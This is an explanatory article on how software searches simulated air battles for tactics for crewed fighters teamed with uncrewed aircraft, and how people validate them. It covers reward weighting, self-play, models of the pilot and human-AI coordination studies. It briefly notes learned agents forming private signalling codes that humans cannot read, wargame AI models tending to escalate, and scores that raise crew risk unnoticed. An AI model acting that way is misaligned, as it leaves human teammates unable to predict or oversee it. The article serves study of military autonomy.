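# Machine-generated tactics for human-machine teams and how people validate them

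## What a tactic for a crewed and uncrewed team is, and what changes when a machine proposes it

Machine-generated tactics are methods of fighting that software finds by running simulated battles repeatedly and keeping what scores well. They are of most interest for human-machine teams, in which people and autonomous vehicles work on one mission, because such teams are new and have few tried methods. A prominent example in the air is the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fly with crewed fighters. The service wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

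Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, name tactics development as one use for machine learning because it can explore new strategies with few restrictions. Because of that freedom, someone has to establish that people can use the tactics the software finds and that those tactics would work outside the simulator.

### Tactics, courses of action and policies

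Military writers usually group tactics, techniques and procedures under one abbreviation, TTPs. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines tactics as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other". Techniques are non-prescriptive ways of performing a mission or task, and procedures are standard, detailed steps that prescribe how to perform one. For two fighters, sending one ahead to draw the enemy's attention while the other attacks from the side is a tactic. A way of sweeping the radar that keeps both enemy aircraft in view is a technique, and the fixed order of switches and radio calls before a missile launch is a procedure. The Lightning Press' *The Art and Science of Tactics*, which restates US Army doctrine, says that crews can repeat techniques and procedures with little judgement but need judgement to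 adapt tactics to each situation.

A course of action is narrower than a tactic because it is a plan for one situation, with named units, places and times. For example, two specific fighters take off at 05:40, patrol a specific line and send the northern aircraft ahead if anything crosses it. The tactic is the reusable pattern in that plan, which an instructor can teach and apply again over different ground.

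A policy differs from a tactic. In machine learning, it is the rule that a learned agent (the software that controls a vehicle) uses to turn what it observes into an action. At every time step, the policy takes in a list of numbers, such as the aircraft's speed, the range to the nearest hostile aircraft and the number of missiles left, and returns another list, such as a turn rate and a throttle setting. It returns an action for any situation the simulator can produce, including many that no planner thought of, but it need not contain anything a reader would recognise as an idea.

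### One fighter and two uncrewed aircraft

For example, a single-seat fighter and two uncrewed aircraft, all carrying radar and air-to-air missiles, might be guarding a stretch of airspace. Two hostile fighters approach head-on from beyond visual range, so the fight will open with radar and long-range missiles.

The case is invented, but US tests have come close to it. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) reports that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes what appears to be the same event with only two Valkyries in total, so the pilots may have shared them.

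The pilot makes the larger decisions. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose onboard software turned them into manoeuvres. In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter acquisition, divides that software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which carries out tactics and tasks. Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* stresses human oversight of weapon release in its account of a live-fire CCA test in July 2026. In the example, then, the pilot chooses the tactic, assigns the roles and consents to each shot. The mission software on each uncrewed aircraft chooses heading, height and speed within the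 order it has received.

Orders and information travel over a tactical data link, a standardised channel for digital messages. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that one pilot sent an uncrewed jet orders for tactical manoeuvres, changed waypoints, patrol patterns and simulated engagements. Uncrewed aircraft can also send information back. In a company release that ESD (2026) carried, General Atomics describes an airborne MQ-20 passing track data on other aircraft to an F-35, although the F-35 was on the ground and its pilot used a tablet in the cockpit.

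It is not settled how much of this one person can handle. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes past suggestions of three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter and quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey's warning about the mental load on operators. Two is below that range. Even so, a tactic that requires the pilot to send a dozen orders in half a minute while flying a fighter is useless, however well it performed in simulation.

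Then the link fails because of jamming or a damaged antenna. The public accounts of these flights give no rule for this case, and Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists operation under interference, or without any instructions, among the things the Air Force still has to test. For this example, assume a simple rule, known to the pilot in advance, that an uncrewed aircraft that has received no message for ten seconds finishes its current turn, holds its fire and flies to an agreed meeting point. It holds its fire because the pilot can no longer send it consent to fire. The cockpit display also stops receiving data from the other two radars, so the pilot has to remember where those aircraft should be heading. A tactic for this team is incomplete without such a rule, and testing it in a simulator with perfect radio will never show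 that the rule is missing.

### Why a winning policy is not yet a tactic

Suppose a search produces a policy for the two uncrewed aircraft, with a software model standing in for the pilot, and the team wins 900 of 1,000 simulated fights. In the replays, the left aircraft flies ahead and turns away, and the hostile fighters often chase it. The right aircraft, which has meanwhile climbed, fires from the side. An experienced pilot would recognise this as a decoy manoeuvre and might well want to learn it.

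The pilot would first ask when the left aircraft turns. In some replays it turns 60 kilometres from the enemy, in others at 40, and in a few it never turns. The policy computes every turn from all of its inputs together and contains no explicit rule for when to turn. The replays also don't make clear what the pilot should do if only one hostile fighter takes the bait.

To get a tactic out of this, somebody has to guess the rule and write it down, such as "the left aircraft turns away at 50 kilometres, or earlier if a hostile radar locks on to it". Engineers can then program the aircraft to follow the rule and run the thousand fights again. If the team still wins about 900, the rule probably captures what mattered. If it wins 600, either the rule is missing something or the success depended on timing finer than a briefing can convey.

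Some forms of software make this translation easier. Gorton and colleagues illustrate a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions, with a stern conversion, in which one aircraft intercepts another. In the diagram, the intercepting aircraft matches the target's speed and height while steering through a series of subgoals, and then converts. A student could learn the manoeuvre from this diagram. The same survey also shows a small neural network, the form that learned policies often take, with three inputs, two hidden layers of four nodes and two outputs. Gorton and colleagues describe the rationale for a network's actions as implicit. Even this small network has 36 connection weights (12, 16 and 8 between successive layers), and a student could not learn when to turn by reading them.

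The two uncrewed aircraft need no briefing and could fly their part of the manoeuvre with the policy as it stands. But the pilot has to fly the third aircraft, decide when to order the decoy and consent to the shot, and can do none of this well without knowing what the other two are about to do. The pilot therefore needs a description that predicts the network's behaviour reliably enough to fly beside the aircraft it controls, but may never need to understand the network in full.

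### How people have produced tactics, and what a machine changes

People have mostly developed tactics through practice. Crews try something, review it in the debrief and pass on what worked. Air Force Space Command's *AFSPCI10-415* (2013) sets this out as a repeating cycle of development, use and review. Weapons schools, which train a service's expert instructors, refine the resulting tactics and spread them. Exercises test them against a live opponent, and operational analysts compare the options with statistics and models. The U.S. Air Force's *Tactics Development Program* (2011) adds formal evaluations to find new tactics where the old ones fall short. Nearly all of this relies on people who have used the equipment, and hardly anyone has that experience with mixed teams. *USAF Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the Air Force set up the unit that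 is to write the first tactics, techniques and procedures for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) only in June 2025. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) still described a formation of several CCAs as a first. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, recalls in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* that he and one colleague began by asking what such a unit should be doing.

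Simulated fights can supply some of the missing practice, but the evidence for a tactic then comes before the explanation. A pilot usually starts with a reason to expect a tactic to work, then looks for evidence. A search produces a win rate first, and people have to work out the reason afterwards, if there is one. The likely errors also differ. Pilots tend to carry over habits from the aircraft they know, which is a fair argument for letting software look for other tactics. Software doesn't have those habits, but it also can't recognise an absurd result, and will return an impossible manoeuvre if the simulator permits it.

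### Score, self-play, solution space and fidelity

A search needs a number to raise. This is the score, which specialists call reward in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and fitness in evolutionary search (variation and selection). In reinforcement learning the agent observes the state of the fight, takes an action and receives a reward, and the algorithm gradually adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected total:

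J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time step t, R is the reward, and E is the average over the possible outcomes of the fight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, a success 100 seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

The scoring rule affects which tactic the machine proposes. Suppose the example team gains one point for each hostile fighter it shoots down and loses one point for each uncrewed aircraft lost. A plan that trades both uncrewed aircraft for both hostile fighters scores 0, and a cautious plan that shoots down one fighter without losing any uncrewed aircraft scores 1. If the penalty for a lost aircraft is cut to 0.2, the trade scores 1.6 and beats the cautious plan, even though the fight is the same.

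The team also needs an enemy. Programmers can write one by hand, but a learning agent soon masters a fixed opponent. In self-play, the agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But both sides may come to share habits that no real enemy has.

The solution space is the set of all tactics that could be expressed in a given simulator, and it grows very quickly. If each of two uncrewed aircraft chooses among eight headings and three heights every ten seconds for two minutes, there are 24 options for one aircraft, 576 for the pair and 576¹² sequences, or roughly 10³³, without counting reactions to the enemy. A billion simulated fights would sample about one in 10²⁴ of them. Most of these sequences are aimless, and many of the rest are small variants of one idea, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to behavioural diversity, meaning how much the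 tactics differ in what the forces do. If the simulator has no radio deception, tactics that use it are outside the space and no search will find them.

Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches real vehicles, sensors, weapons and people. Higher fidelity usually slows the simulation, so fewer fights can be run. Gorton and colleagues also report this trade-off from earlier work, and they cite another survey whose authors thought realistic scenarios and simulations mattered more to progress in autonomous air combat than elaborate learning models. Where fidelity is poor, a search can find simulator artefacts, which are tactics that win only because of an error or omission in the simulator. For example, if the simulated pilot consents to every shot in a tenth of a second, the decoy manoeuvre may depend on a reaction no human has.

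### From search to approval

A candidate has to pass through five steps before a squadron can use it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A simulator, a score and an opponent | Many candidates, each with a score | The winners are artefacts, or the search has tried only one corner of the solution space |
| Screening | All the candidates | A list short enough to read | Automatic filters keep fifty versions of one idea and drop the odd one that was worth having |
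| Expert judgement | Replays and draft descriptions | A tactic in words, with the experts' reservations | Experts see a familiar manoeuvre that is not there, or reject a sound one because it looks strange |
| Trial | The written tactic, crews, cockpit simulators and aircraft | Evidence about real people and equipment | There are too few runs, or the opponent is too easy |
| Approval | The text and the evidence | Permission to teach or use the tactic | The evidence comes from conditions unlike those of intended use |

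A candidate tactic may also return to an earlier stage. If pilots in a trial cannot give the order for the decoy in time, engineers may have to model a slower pilot in the simulator and search again. A tactic may also go back because of its exploitability, which is how much an opponent who has studied it can gain against it. For example, an enemy who knows that the left aircraft is bait can ignore it and look for the one on the right.

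Validation means gathering evidence that a tactic works as claimed in the conditions where it is meant to be used, and it spans the middle three steps. Part of this sequence already exists for CCA. ClearanceJobs' *Meet the Air Force's Newest Squadron* (2025) describes a plan for the new unit to work through employment concepts in simulation and then check the results in live flights, though it does not describe software proposing the tactics. Approval is a separate decision by an authorised person or body. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Development* (2023) distinguishes doctrine, which includes TTPs, from concepts, which it treats as unproven ideas that need rigorous testing. By that distinction, a policy that the search has just produced is at most a concept, even if it wins 900 fights in 1,000.

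## What the machine searches: the simulator, the score and the stand-in for the human teammate

The machine searches for tactics inside a game that people have built. They decide what each simulated aircraft can see and do, how the fight unfolds, what earns points, and how the enemy and the human pilot behave. The machine looks for the best tactic under those decisions, and changing any of them can change the answer.

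### The fight as a game

Written formally, the fight is a game of several players with partial information.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example team |
|---|---|---|
| N | The players | The pilot, two uncrewed aircraft and two hostile fighters |
| S | All possible states; sₜ is the true situation at step t | Position, speed, fuel and missiles of all five aircraft, and whether the data link works |
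| Aᵢ | The actions open to player i; aₜ is the joint action, one from every player | Turn, climb, fire, consent to a shot |
| Oᵢ | What player i can observe | Its own radar picture and whatever arrives over the link |
| T(s, a, s′) | The transition rule: the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′ | Flight dynamics, radar detection, missile hits |
| R(s, a) | The score for one step | Points for a hostile fighter shot down, minus points for losses |
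| ρ₀ | The probabilities of the starting states | Where the hostile fighters appear, and how high |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps | Two minutes of one-second steps |

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) use definitions close to this one for a cooking game in which two players share one score. Air combat also needs the separate observations, because no aircraft sees everything.

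Each player has its own policy π, which can use only what that player has observed so far. With π_U for the two uncrewed aircraft, π_P for the pilot and π_E for the enemy, the team's expected score is

J(π_U, π_P, π_E) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H.

The engineers want a π_U that makes J large. But J also depends on the pilot and the enemy, so they have to make assumptions about both and decide how often information goes missing. If the data link fails, the fight does not change, but each uncrewed aircraft observes only its own radar picture. A policy that relied on the other aircraft's radar will cope with this only if the simulator sometimes cut the link during training.

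Few existing simulators suit this work. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) lists what the US Army Research Laboratory needed. Outside software had to be able to read the simulator's state and send it actions. The simulator had to run faster than real time, in many parallel copies and with varied starting conditions, while still reproducing terrain, visibility, communications and weapon ranges realistically. Goecks and colleagues found no simulator that met all these requirements and adapted two, the commercial strategy game *StarCraft II* and a military simulator called OpSim.

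*Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (Papasimeon and Benke, 2021) describes ACE0, a small simulator built by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Most new users finished its tutorials in a day or two, whereas a production simulator typically requires a two-week course. ACE0 has lower fidelity than a production simulator, so a tactic found in it is a reason to look further but not evidence about real aircraft.

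### How many tactics there are to try

Suppose the fighter and the two uncrewed aircraft each choose among ten manoeuvres at six points in the fight. Each point offers 10³ combinations, so six points give (10³)⁶ = 10¹⁸ sequences. At 1,000 simulated fights a second, trying each sequence once would take 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years.

A thousand fights a second is already fast. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed a ten-minute fight takes 0.06 seconds, so reaching 1,000 fights a second would take about 60 simulators running in parallel. Even a very simple game can fall short of that rate. Zhang and colleagues trained their cooking agents at around 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, which is 150 games a second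 if each lasts 200 steps.

The count of 10¹⁸ is also too low because it treats a tactic as a fixed sequence of actions, while a useful tactic reacts to events. If each aircraft checks one yes-or-no fact before every decision, such as whether a hostile radar has locked on to it, its rule needs an action for each answer at all six decision points. That gives 10¹² possible rules for one aircraft and 10³⁶ for three, still without counting the enemy's choices.

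No search tries every sequence in the full space, and designers usually shrink the space before searching it. With five manoeuvres and four decision points, there are (5³)⁴ sequences, about 244 million, and the same computer can try them all in under three days.

Limiting the decision points and manoeuvres rules out some tactics. In a two-minute fight, four decision points fall 30 seconds apart. Two formations closing at a combined 600 metres a second cover 18 kilometres between decisions, so a decoy that should turn away when a hostile radar locks on may not turn until the formations are up to 18 kilometres closer. The shorter list of manoeuvres may also leave out climbing, which the other aircraft needs to do before it attacks.

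With a shorter horizon, the simulation ends before some tactics show their benefit, such as provoking the enemy into firing early and attacking once its missiles are gone. It also ends before the drawbacks of some bad tactics appear. For example, a simulation that stops after two minutes never shows an aircraft running out of fuel on the way home.

Designers can instead make the actions larger. In ACE0, an agent can work with basic commands such as turning left or speeding up, or with ready-made behaviours such as "pure pursuit", which points the aircraft straight at its target. Larger actions shrink the search space and make the result easier to explain. Papasimeon and Benke note that the level of abstraction strongly affects how analysts can present a study's findings. They also argue that hand-written behaviour encodes current practice with existing aircraft, and that people are unlikely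 to operate autonomous aircraft in the same way. A search that combines hand-written manoeuvres can find a new order for them or a new division of roles between aircraft, but the manoeuvres still come from current practice, which the search was meant to go beyond.

### How the score decides the tactic

Papasimeon and Benke give three scores for the stern conversion, a manoeuvre in which one aircraft moves in behind another. All three use two angles. The aspect angle (AA) measures how far the pursuer is from the line directly behind the target. The antenna train angle (ATA) measures how far the pursuer's nose points away from the target. Both are zero when the pursuer is directly behind the target and pointing at it.

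The simplest score gives one point whenever both angles are at most 90 degrees. Another rises gradually as the pursuer gets into place:

S₂ = ½ [ (1 − AA/π) + (1 − ATA/π) ] · exp( −|r − d| / πk )

Here the angles are in radians, r is the range, d is the desired range, and k sets how quickly the score falls as r moves away from d. The strictest score follows the conditions for firing a weapon from behind. It gives one point only if AA is at most 60 degrees, ATA is at most 30 degrees, the range suits the weapon and the difference in speed is small.

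A pursuer at the desired range with both angles at 45 degrees gets 1 on the simplest score, 0.75 on the gradual one and 0 on the strictest. If the same pursuer were 50 kilometres further back, it would still get 1 on the simplest score, which does not depend on range, so an agent trained on that score gains nothing by closing in.

The strict score is closest to what a pilot cares about, but it is hard to learn from because an untrained agent almost never earns any points. Designers often add temporary points for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. In their cooking game, Carroll and colleagues gave agents some reward for putting an onion in the pot or picking up a dish while soup was cooking, and reduced these rewards to zero over training. The extra points speed up learning but also steer the agent towards the approach the designers had in mind.

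A score for a whole mission has to combine different kinds of things on one scale. In the hypothetical case below, the example team can either send an uncrewed aircraft ahead as a decoy or have the crewed fighter lead the attack.

| | Decoy | Fighter leads | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mission success | 0.80 | 0.75 | +10 |
| Expected uncrewed aircraft lost | 0.9 | 0.2 | −w each |
| Chance of losing the crew | 0.01 | 0.04 | −50 |
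| Fuel, in tonnes | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 each |
| Time, in minutes | 6 | 4 | −0.05 each |

The decoy scores 8.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.9w, or 6.8 − 0.9w, where w is the number of points an uncrewed aircraft is worth. Leading with the fighter scores 7.5 − 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2w, or 5.0 − 0.2w. The decoy scores higher if w is 1, by 5.9 to 4.8, but the fighter-led attack scores higher if w is 4, by 4.2 to 3.2. The ranking reverses when w is about 2.6.

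Somebody raised the penalty for losing an uncrewed aircraft, perhaps because the squadron was running short of them, and the recommended tactic now carries four times the risk to the crew. Nobody decided to put the pilot in more danger. If the penalty for losing the crew is doubled to 100, the decoy scores higher again, 2.7 to 2.2. The weights express how much equipment a commander would give up to protect a person, so a commander should know what they are and agree to them.

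Gorton and colleagues describe an alternative in which the reward is a list with one number for each objective. Because the numbers are kept separate, people can see what they would lose with each tactic before anyone settles on the weights.

The discount factor can also change the result, though a planner could easily mistake it for a technical detail. Goecks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with small simulated attacks on a stationary defender. Changing the discount factor could make the learned attack follow different principles of war, such as mass (the concentration of force).

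### Who plays the enemy

Programmers can script the enemy, train it, or let a person play it. A scripted enemy takes few resources and is repeatable, but Gorton and colleagues report that the simulated forces in today's pilot training act predictably and that instructors have to control much of the forces' behaviour by hand. A tactic that beats a predictable enemy may not work against any other opponent.

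This affects what we can conclude from a win rate. Goecks and colleagues review work in which a learned air-defence commander won more often than human experts. But the attackers' routes and formations were either fixed or random, so the result doesn't measure how well the defence would do against an attacker who had studied it.

A learned enemy can adapt, but it needs its own score. The simplest choice is the negative of the team's score. In the decoy example, this means that the points assigned to an uncrewed aircraft, which were meant to express how much the Air Force values it, also affect how easily the simulated enemy is fooled. If the mission is worth 10 points and the aircraft is worth 1, the enemy gains little by chasing the decoy. Raising the aircraft's value to 4 points gives the enemy more reason to chase it.

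The Air Force plans to use similar software for both sides. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the service asked industry for wargames in which AI agents represent "every entity" and can play against each other, against people or alongside them. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's Integrated Capabilities Office and its Studies and Analysis division, said that the tools the department uses to explore concepts and courses of action for its own "blue" side work equally well for the adversary's "red" side, and that it intends to use them for both.

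These are plans, but one system is already in use. Stassis reports that the Air Force first used WarMatrix, an AI-powered wargaming environment, in a two-week event in March 2026 with more than 150 people. The service credited it with faster scenario development and a more traceable process. These benefits are useful in a wargame but are not evidence that WarMatrix can find a tactic.

Using the same tools for both sides saves work and makes the enemy more active, but it can also give both sides the same blind spots. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do", and the Air Force is working with the intelligence community on how they might use AI. He also suggested building personas of commanders and operators to bring the confusion of war into the games. A persona's accuracy depends on what its builders know about the person, and Losey notes that China has not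 recently fought a major regional conflict that the United States could observe. AI models may also have a more general bias. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discuss why they tend to choose escalation when the stakes are open-ended. A simulated enemy with that habit would bias the search towards tactics suited to opponents who always press the attack.

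### Who stands in for the pilot

Errors in the model of the pilot can do more harm than errors in the model of the enemy. Carroll and colleagues show why with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the software plans for the worst and picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and the human opponent's mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative game, the software picks a branch because the best joint result there is 8, but the human partner makes the wrong move and both get 1, the lowest result in the game.

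The decoy manoeuvre is cooperative in this way, because the left aircraft has given up its position for nothing if the pilot approves the other aircraft's shot too late.

A live pilot would be the most realistic partner, but no one has time to play as many games as the search needs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that learned agents play millions of games against themselves and can rarely play anywhere near that many with people. In one experiment with the card game Hanabi, described below, each person took about two hours to play six scored games and answer the surveys. At three games an hour, one person playing day and night would need 38 years to finish a million games.

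Programmers can script a pilot instead, for example one who consents after three to eight seconds and misses one message in twenty. Gorton and colleagues warn that turning expert interviews into code in this way is laborious and can lose essential knowledge at each step. Scripts can still bring some human habits into training. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with partners that included a learned agent, which had trained with a scripted agent whose rules came from human play.

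The easiest way to simulate the pilot is to use a copy of the learning agent. The copy is always available, improves with practice and can be built without interviews. But it reacts exactly as the agent predicts, which a human pilot won't do.

### Agents that cook well with themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves, some within a population of learned agents, and some with an imitation of a human player.

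They built the imitation with behaviour cloning, which fits a model to recorded play so that it predicts a person's next action from the current situation. They had about 16 recorded games between two people for each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to build the model that the agent trained with, and the other half to build a separate model that stood in for the human in the tests. If they had used the same model for both, an agent could have scored well by exploiting that model's quirks.

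Agents trained with other agents did very well together but much worse with the simulated human. Agents trained with the imitation did better with the simulated human. The pattern was weaker but still held when 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than both other types, clearly leading in three kitchens and roughly tying in two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because real people work out an odd partner's habits and adjust to them, which their simulated human could not do.

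In one kitchen, the self-trained agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. Two uncrewed aircraft that had learned to expect the fighter on one side could similarly get in its way while flying at several hundred metres a second.

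The imitation also sometimes froze, so the researchers made it take a random action after three steps in the same place. Training with it helped less in the two kitchens where it predicted people badly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reported that even the agents trained with human data could stall in the simplest kitchen when a person did something as ordinary as leaving plates on several counters.

The shortage of data is worse for mixed air teams. Carroll and colleagues could recruit players for their cooking game online, but so few pilots have flown with uncrewed aircraft that any recordings will reflect the early habits of a handful of people. A machine search is attractive for these teams because they are new, but for the same reason it lacks a good model of the pilot.

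A person may also want something that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though tomato soup takes many more moves. An agent that had trained only with partners making onion soup spoiled the cook's plan. A machine teammate could do the same to a pilot who stays clear of a border for reasons nobody put into the simulator.

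### What Hanabi players thought of their partners

In Hanabi, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a few restricted hints. The players try to build five piles of cards in order, for up to 25 points. Agents that train together can turn the hints into a private code. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code no person would guess.

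*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores that show how much such codes can matter. One learned agent averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with other agents. An improved version averaged 21.1 with other agents but only 9.2 with people. The test conditions differed, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that success with unfamiliar software is not enough to show that an agent will succeed with people.

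Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 29 people played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, a learned agent designed to avoid private codes and work with unfamiliar partners. The players did not know which was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and understood it better. One complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

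Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they scored higher with Other-Play. One scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Experienced players rated Other-Play most harshly, while novices rated the two about equally. This difference matters for air combat because the first users will be experts.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played with eight kinds of agent. Unlike in the earlier experiment, SmartBot and Other-Play got comparable ratings. One possible reason is that 19 of the 29 players in the earlier experiment rated themselves as experienced, and the objections to Other-Play came from such players.

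Some of the highest ratings in 2025 went to agents trained by off-belief learning, so people do not object to partners simply because they are learned. In the method's basic form, the agent acts on what the cards and hints literally show and reads no private meaning into its partner's moves. More advanced versions assume a partner who plays this way.

The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated a partner (0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that played at random). Obvious blunders seemed to matter more than their rarity would suggest. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable one percentage point more often is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point teamwork scale. The exact figure is uncertain because, apart from the random player, the agents differed by only about half a percentage point on this measure. None of their measures strongly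 predicted people's preferences, and they doubt that anyone will find a general-purpose score for training good teammates.

### Varied partners and varied settings

If nobody can model the pilot accurately, engineers can train the machine with many different simulated pilots and hope that real ones fall within their range. They can also vary the setting. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports the idea. Its agents trained only with themselves, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. They cooperated better with people than agents that had trained with varied partners in a single kitchen.

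Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety. They first trained a set of partners on many generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each, so that the set included weak players as well as strong ones. They then trained a new agent to do well on average over the partners and the kitchens. In the notation used above, with P for the set of simulated pilots and M for the set of scenarios, this means choosing π_U to maximise

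E[ J(π_U, π_P, π_E; m) ], with π_P drawn from P and m drawn from M.

The agent also had to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so predicting it encourages the agent to keep track of its partner.

In a simpler game where two players must meet at the same goal, self-play across many settings scored about half as much as the combined method when both the partner and the setting were new. In *Overcooked*, 73 people played with six types of agent in two kitchens. Agents trained with the combined method scored highest, even though they had never trained on those kitchens and four of the other five types had. The players also found them more adaptable and less frustrating.

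This is the most useful result for mixed air teams, because the method needs no recordings of people. Engineers could vary the simulated pilot's delays, errors and preferred side of the formation, along with the enemy's starting position. But the evidence comes from online volunteers doing a simulated soup-making task for 200 time steps, and simulated pilots can still fail to reproduce some of what real pilots do under fire.

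Varied partners also do not settle how to handle moves that only look like blunders. Siu and colleagues (2025) recall move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later saw as pivotal. They suggest either training such moves out of the machine teammate or explaining them to the person beforehand. Training them out could remove the new tactics that the search is meant to find. A decoy that turns away from the enemy looks as if it is fleeing, so the pilot needs to know before take-off that the turn is part of the tactic.

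## Search by variation and selection: evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate tactics, runs each one in the simulator, and builds the next population from altered copies of those that scored well. It needs only a score from the simulator, so engineers can use it even when they cannot calculate which change would improve a tactic.

### One generation, step by step

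First, the engineers have to write the tactic in a form that a program can cut up and alter, called the encoding. For the decoy manoeuvre, they might describe each candidate by three numbers, D, θ and h, in one condition-action rule: if the nearest hostile fighter is within D kilometres, the left aircraft turns away by θ degrees and the right aircraft climbs by h kilometres.

Suppose the population holds four such rules, each rule fights 100 simulated battles, and they win 45, 35, 15 and 5. In one common form of selection, a rule's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness f:

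pᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

The best rule therefore has a 45 per cent chance of being chosen each time the algorithm draws a parent, and the worst has a 5 per cent chance. Weak rules keep a small chance because one of their numbers may be good.

Say the algorithm draws the two best rules, A and B. Recombination cuts both lists at the same place, here after the first number, and swaps the parts after the cut to make two children. Mutation then makes a small random change, in this case shortening the first child's distance from 60 to 52 kilometres.

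| | Turn when enemy is within | Left aircraft turns by | Right aircraft climbs by | Wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 km | 90° | 1 km | 45 |
| Rule B | 40 km | 150° | 3 km | 35 |
| First child | 52 km | 150° | 3 km | 61 |
| Second child | 40 km | 90° | 1 km | 20 |

In this invented case, rule A turned in time but left the right-hand aircraft too low to attack, while rule B gained enough height but turned too late. The first child combines the better parts of both rules, while the second combines the worse parts and will probably not be selected as a parent. Many algorithms also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost to a harmful mutation. The cycle then repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

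The win counts are also uncertain. With 100 fights, chance typically moves a count near 45 by about five in either direction, so A's lead over B could be luck. Reducing that error to one percentage point would take about 2,500 fights per rule. Searches usually run far fewer, so some candidates survive by luck.

### Competing rules and the X-31

A learning classifier system applies the same cycle to many small rules that work together. In the traditional form, each rule's condition is a string of 1s, 0s and "don't care" marks (#). If the three positions stand for "enemy ahead", "enemy close" and "own speed high", the string 11# matches a close enemy ahead at any speed. The rules that match the current situation compete to choose the action, and a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm that works on such strings) breeds new rules from those that have performed well. Scoring each rule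 correctly is difficult because dozens of rules may act during one fight, and the result does not show which of them caused it.

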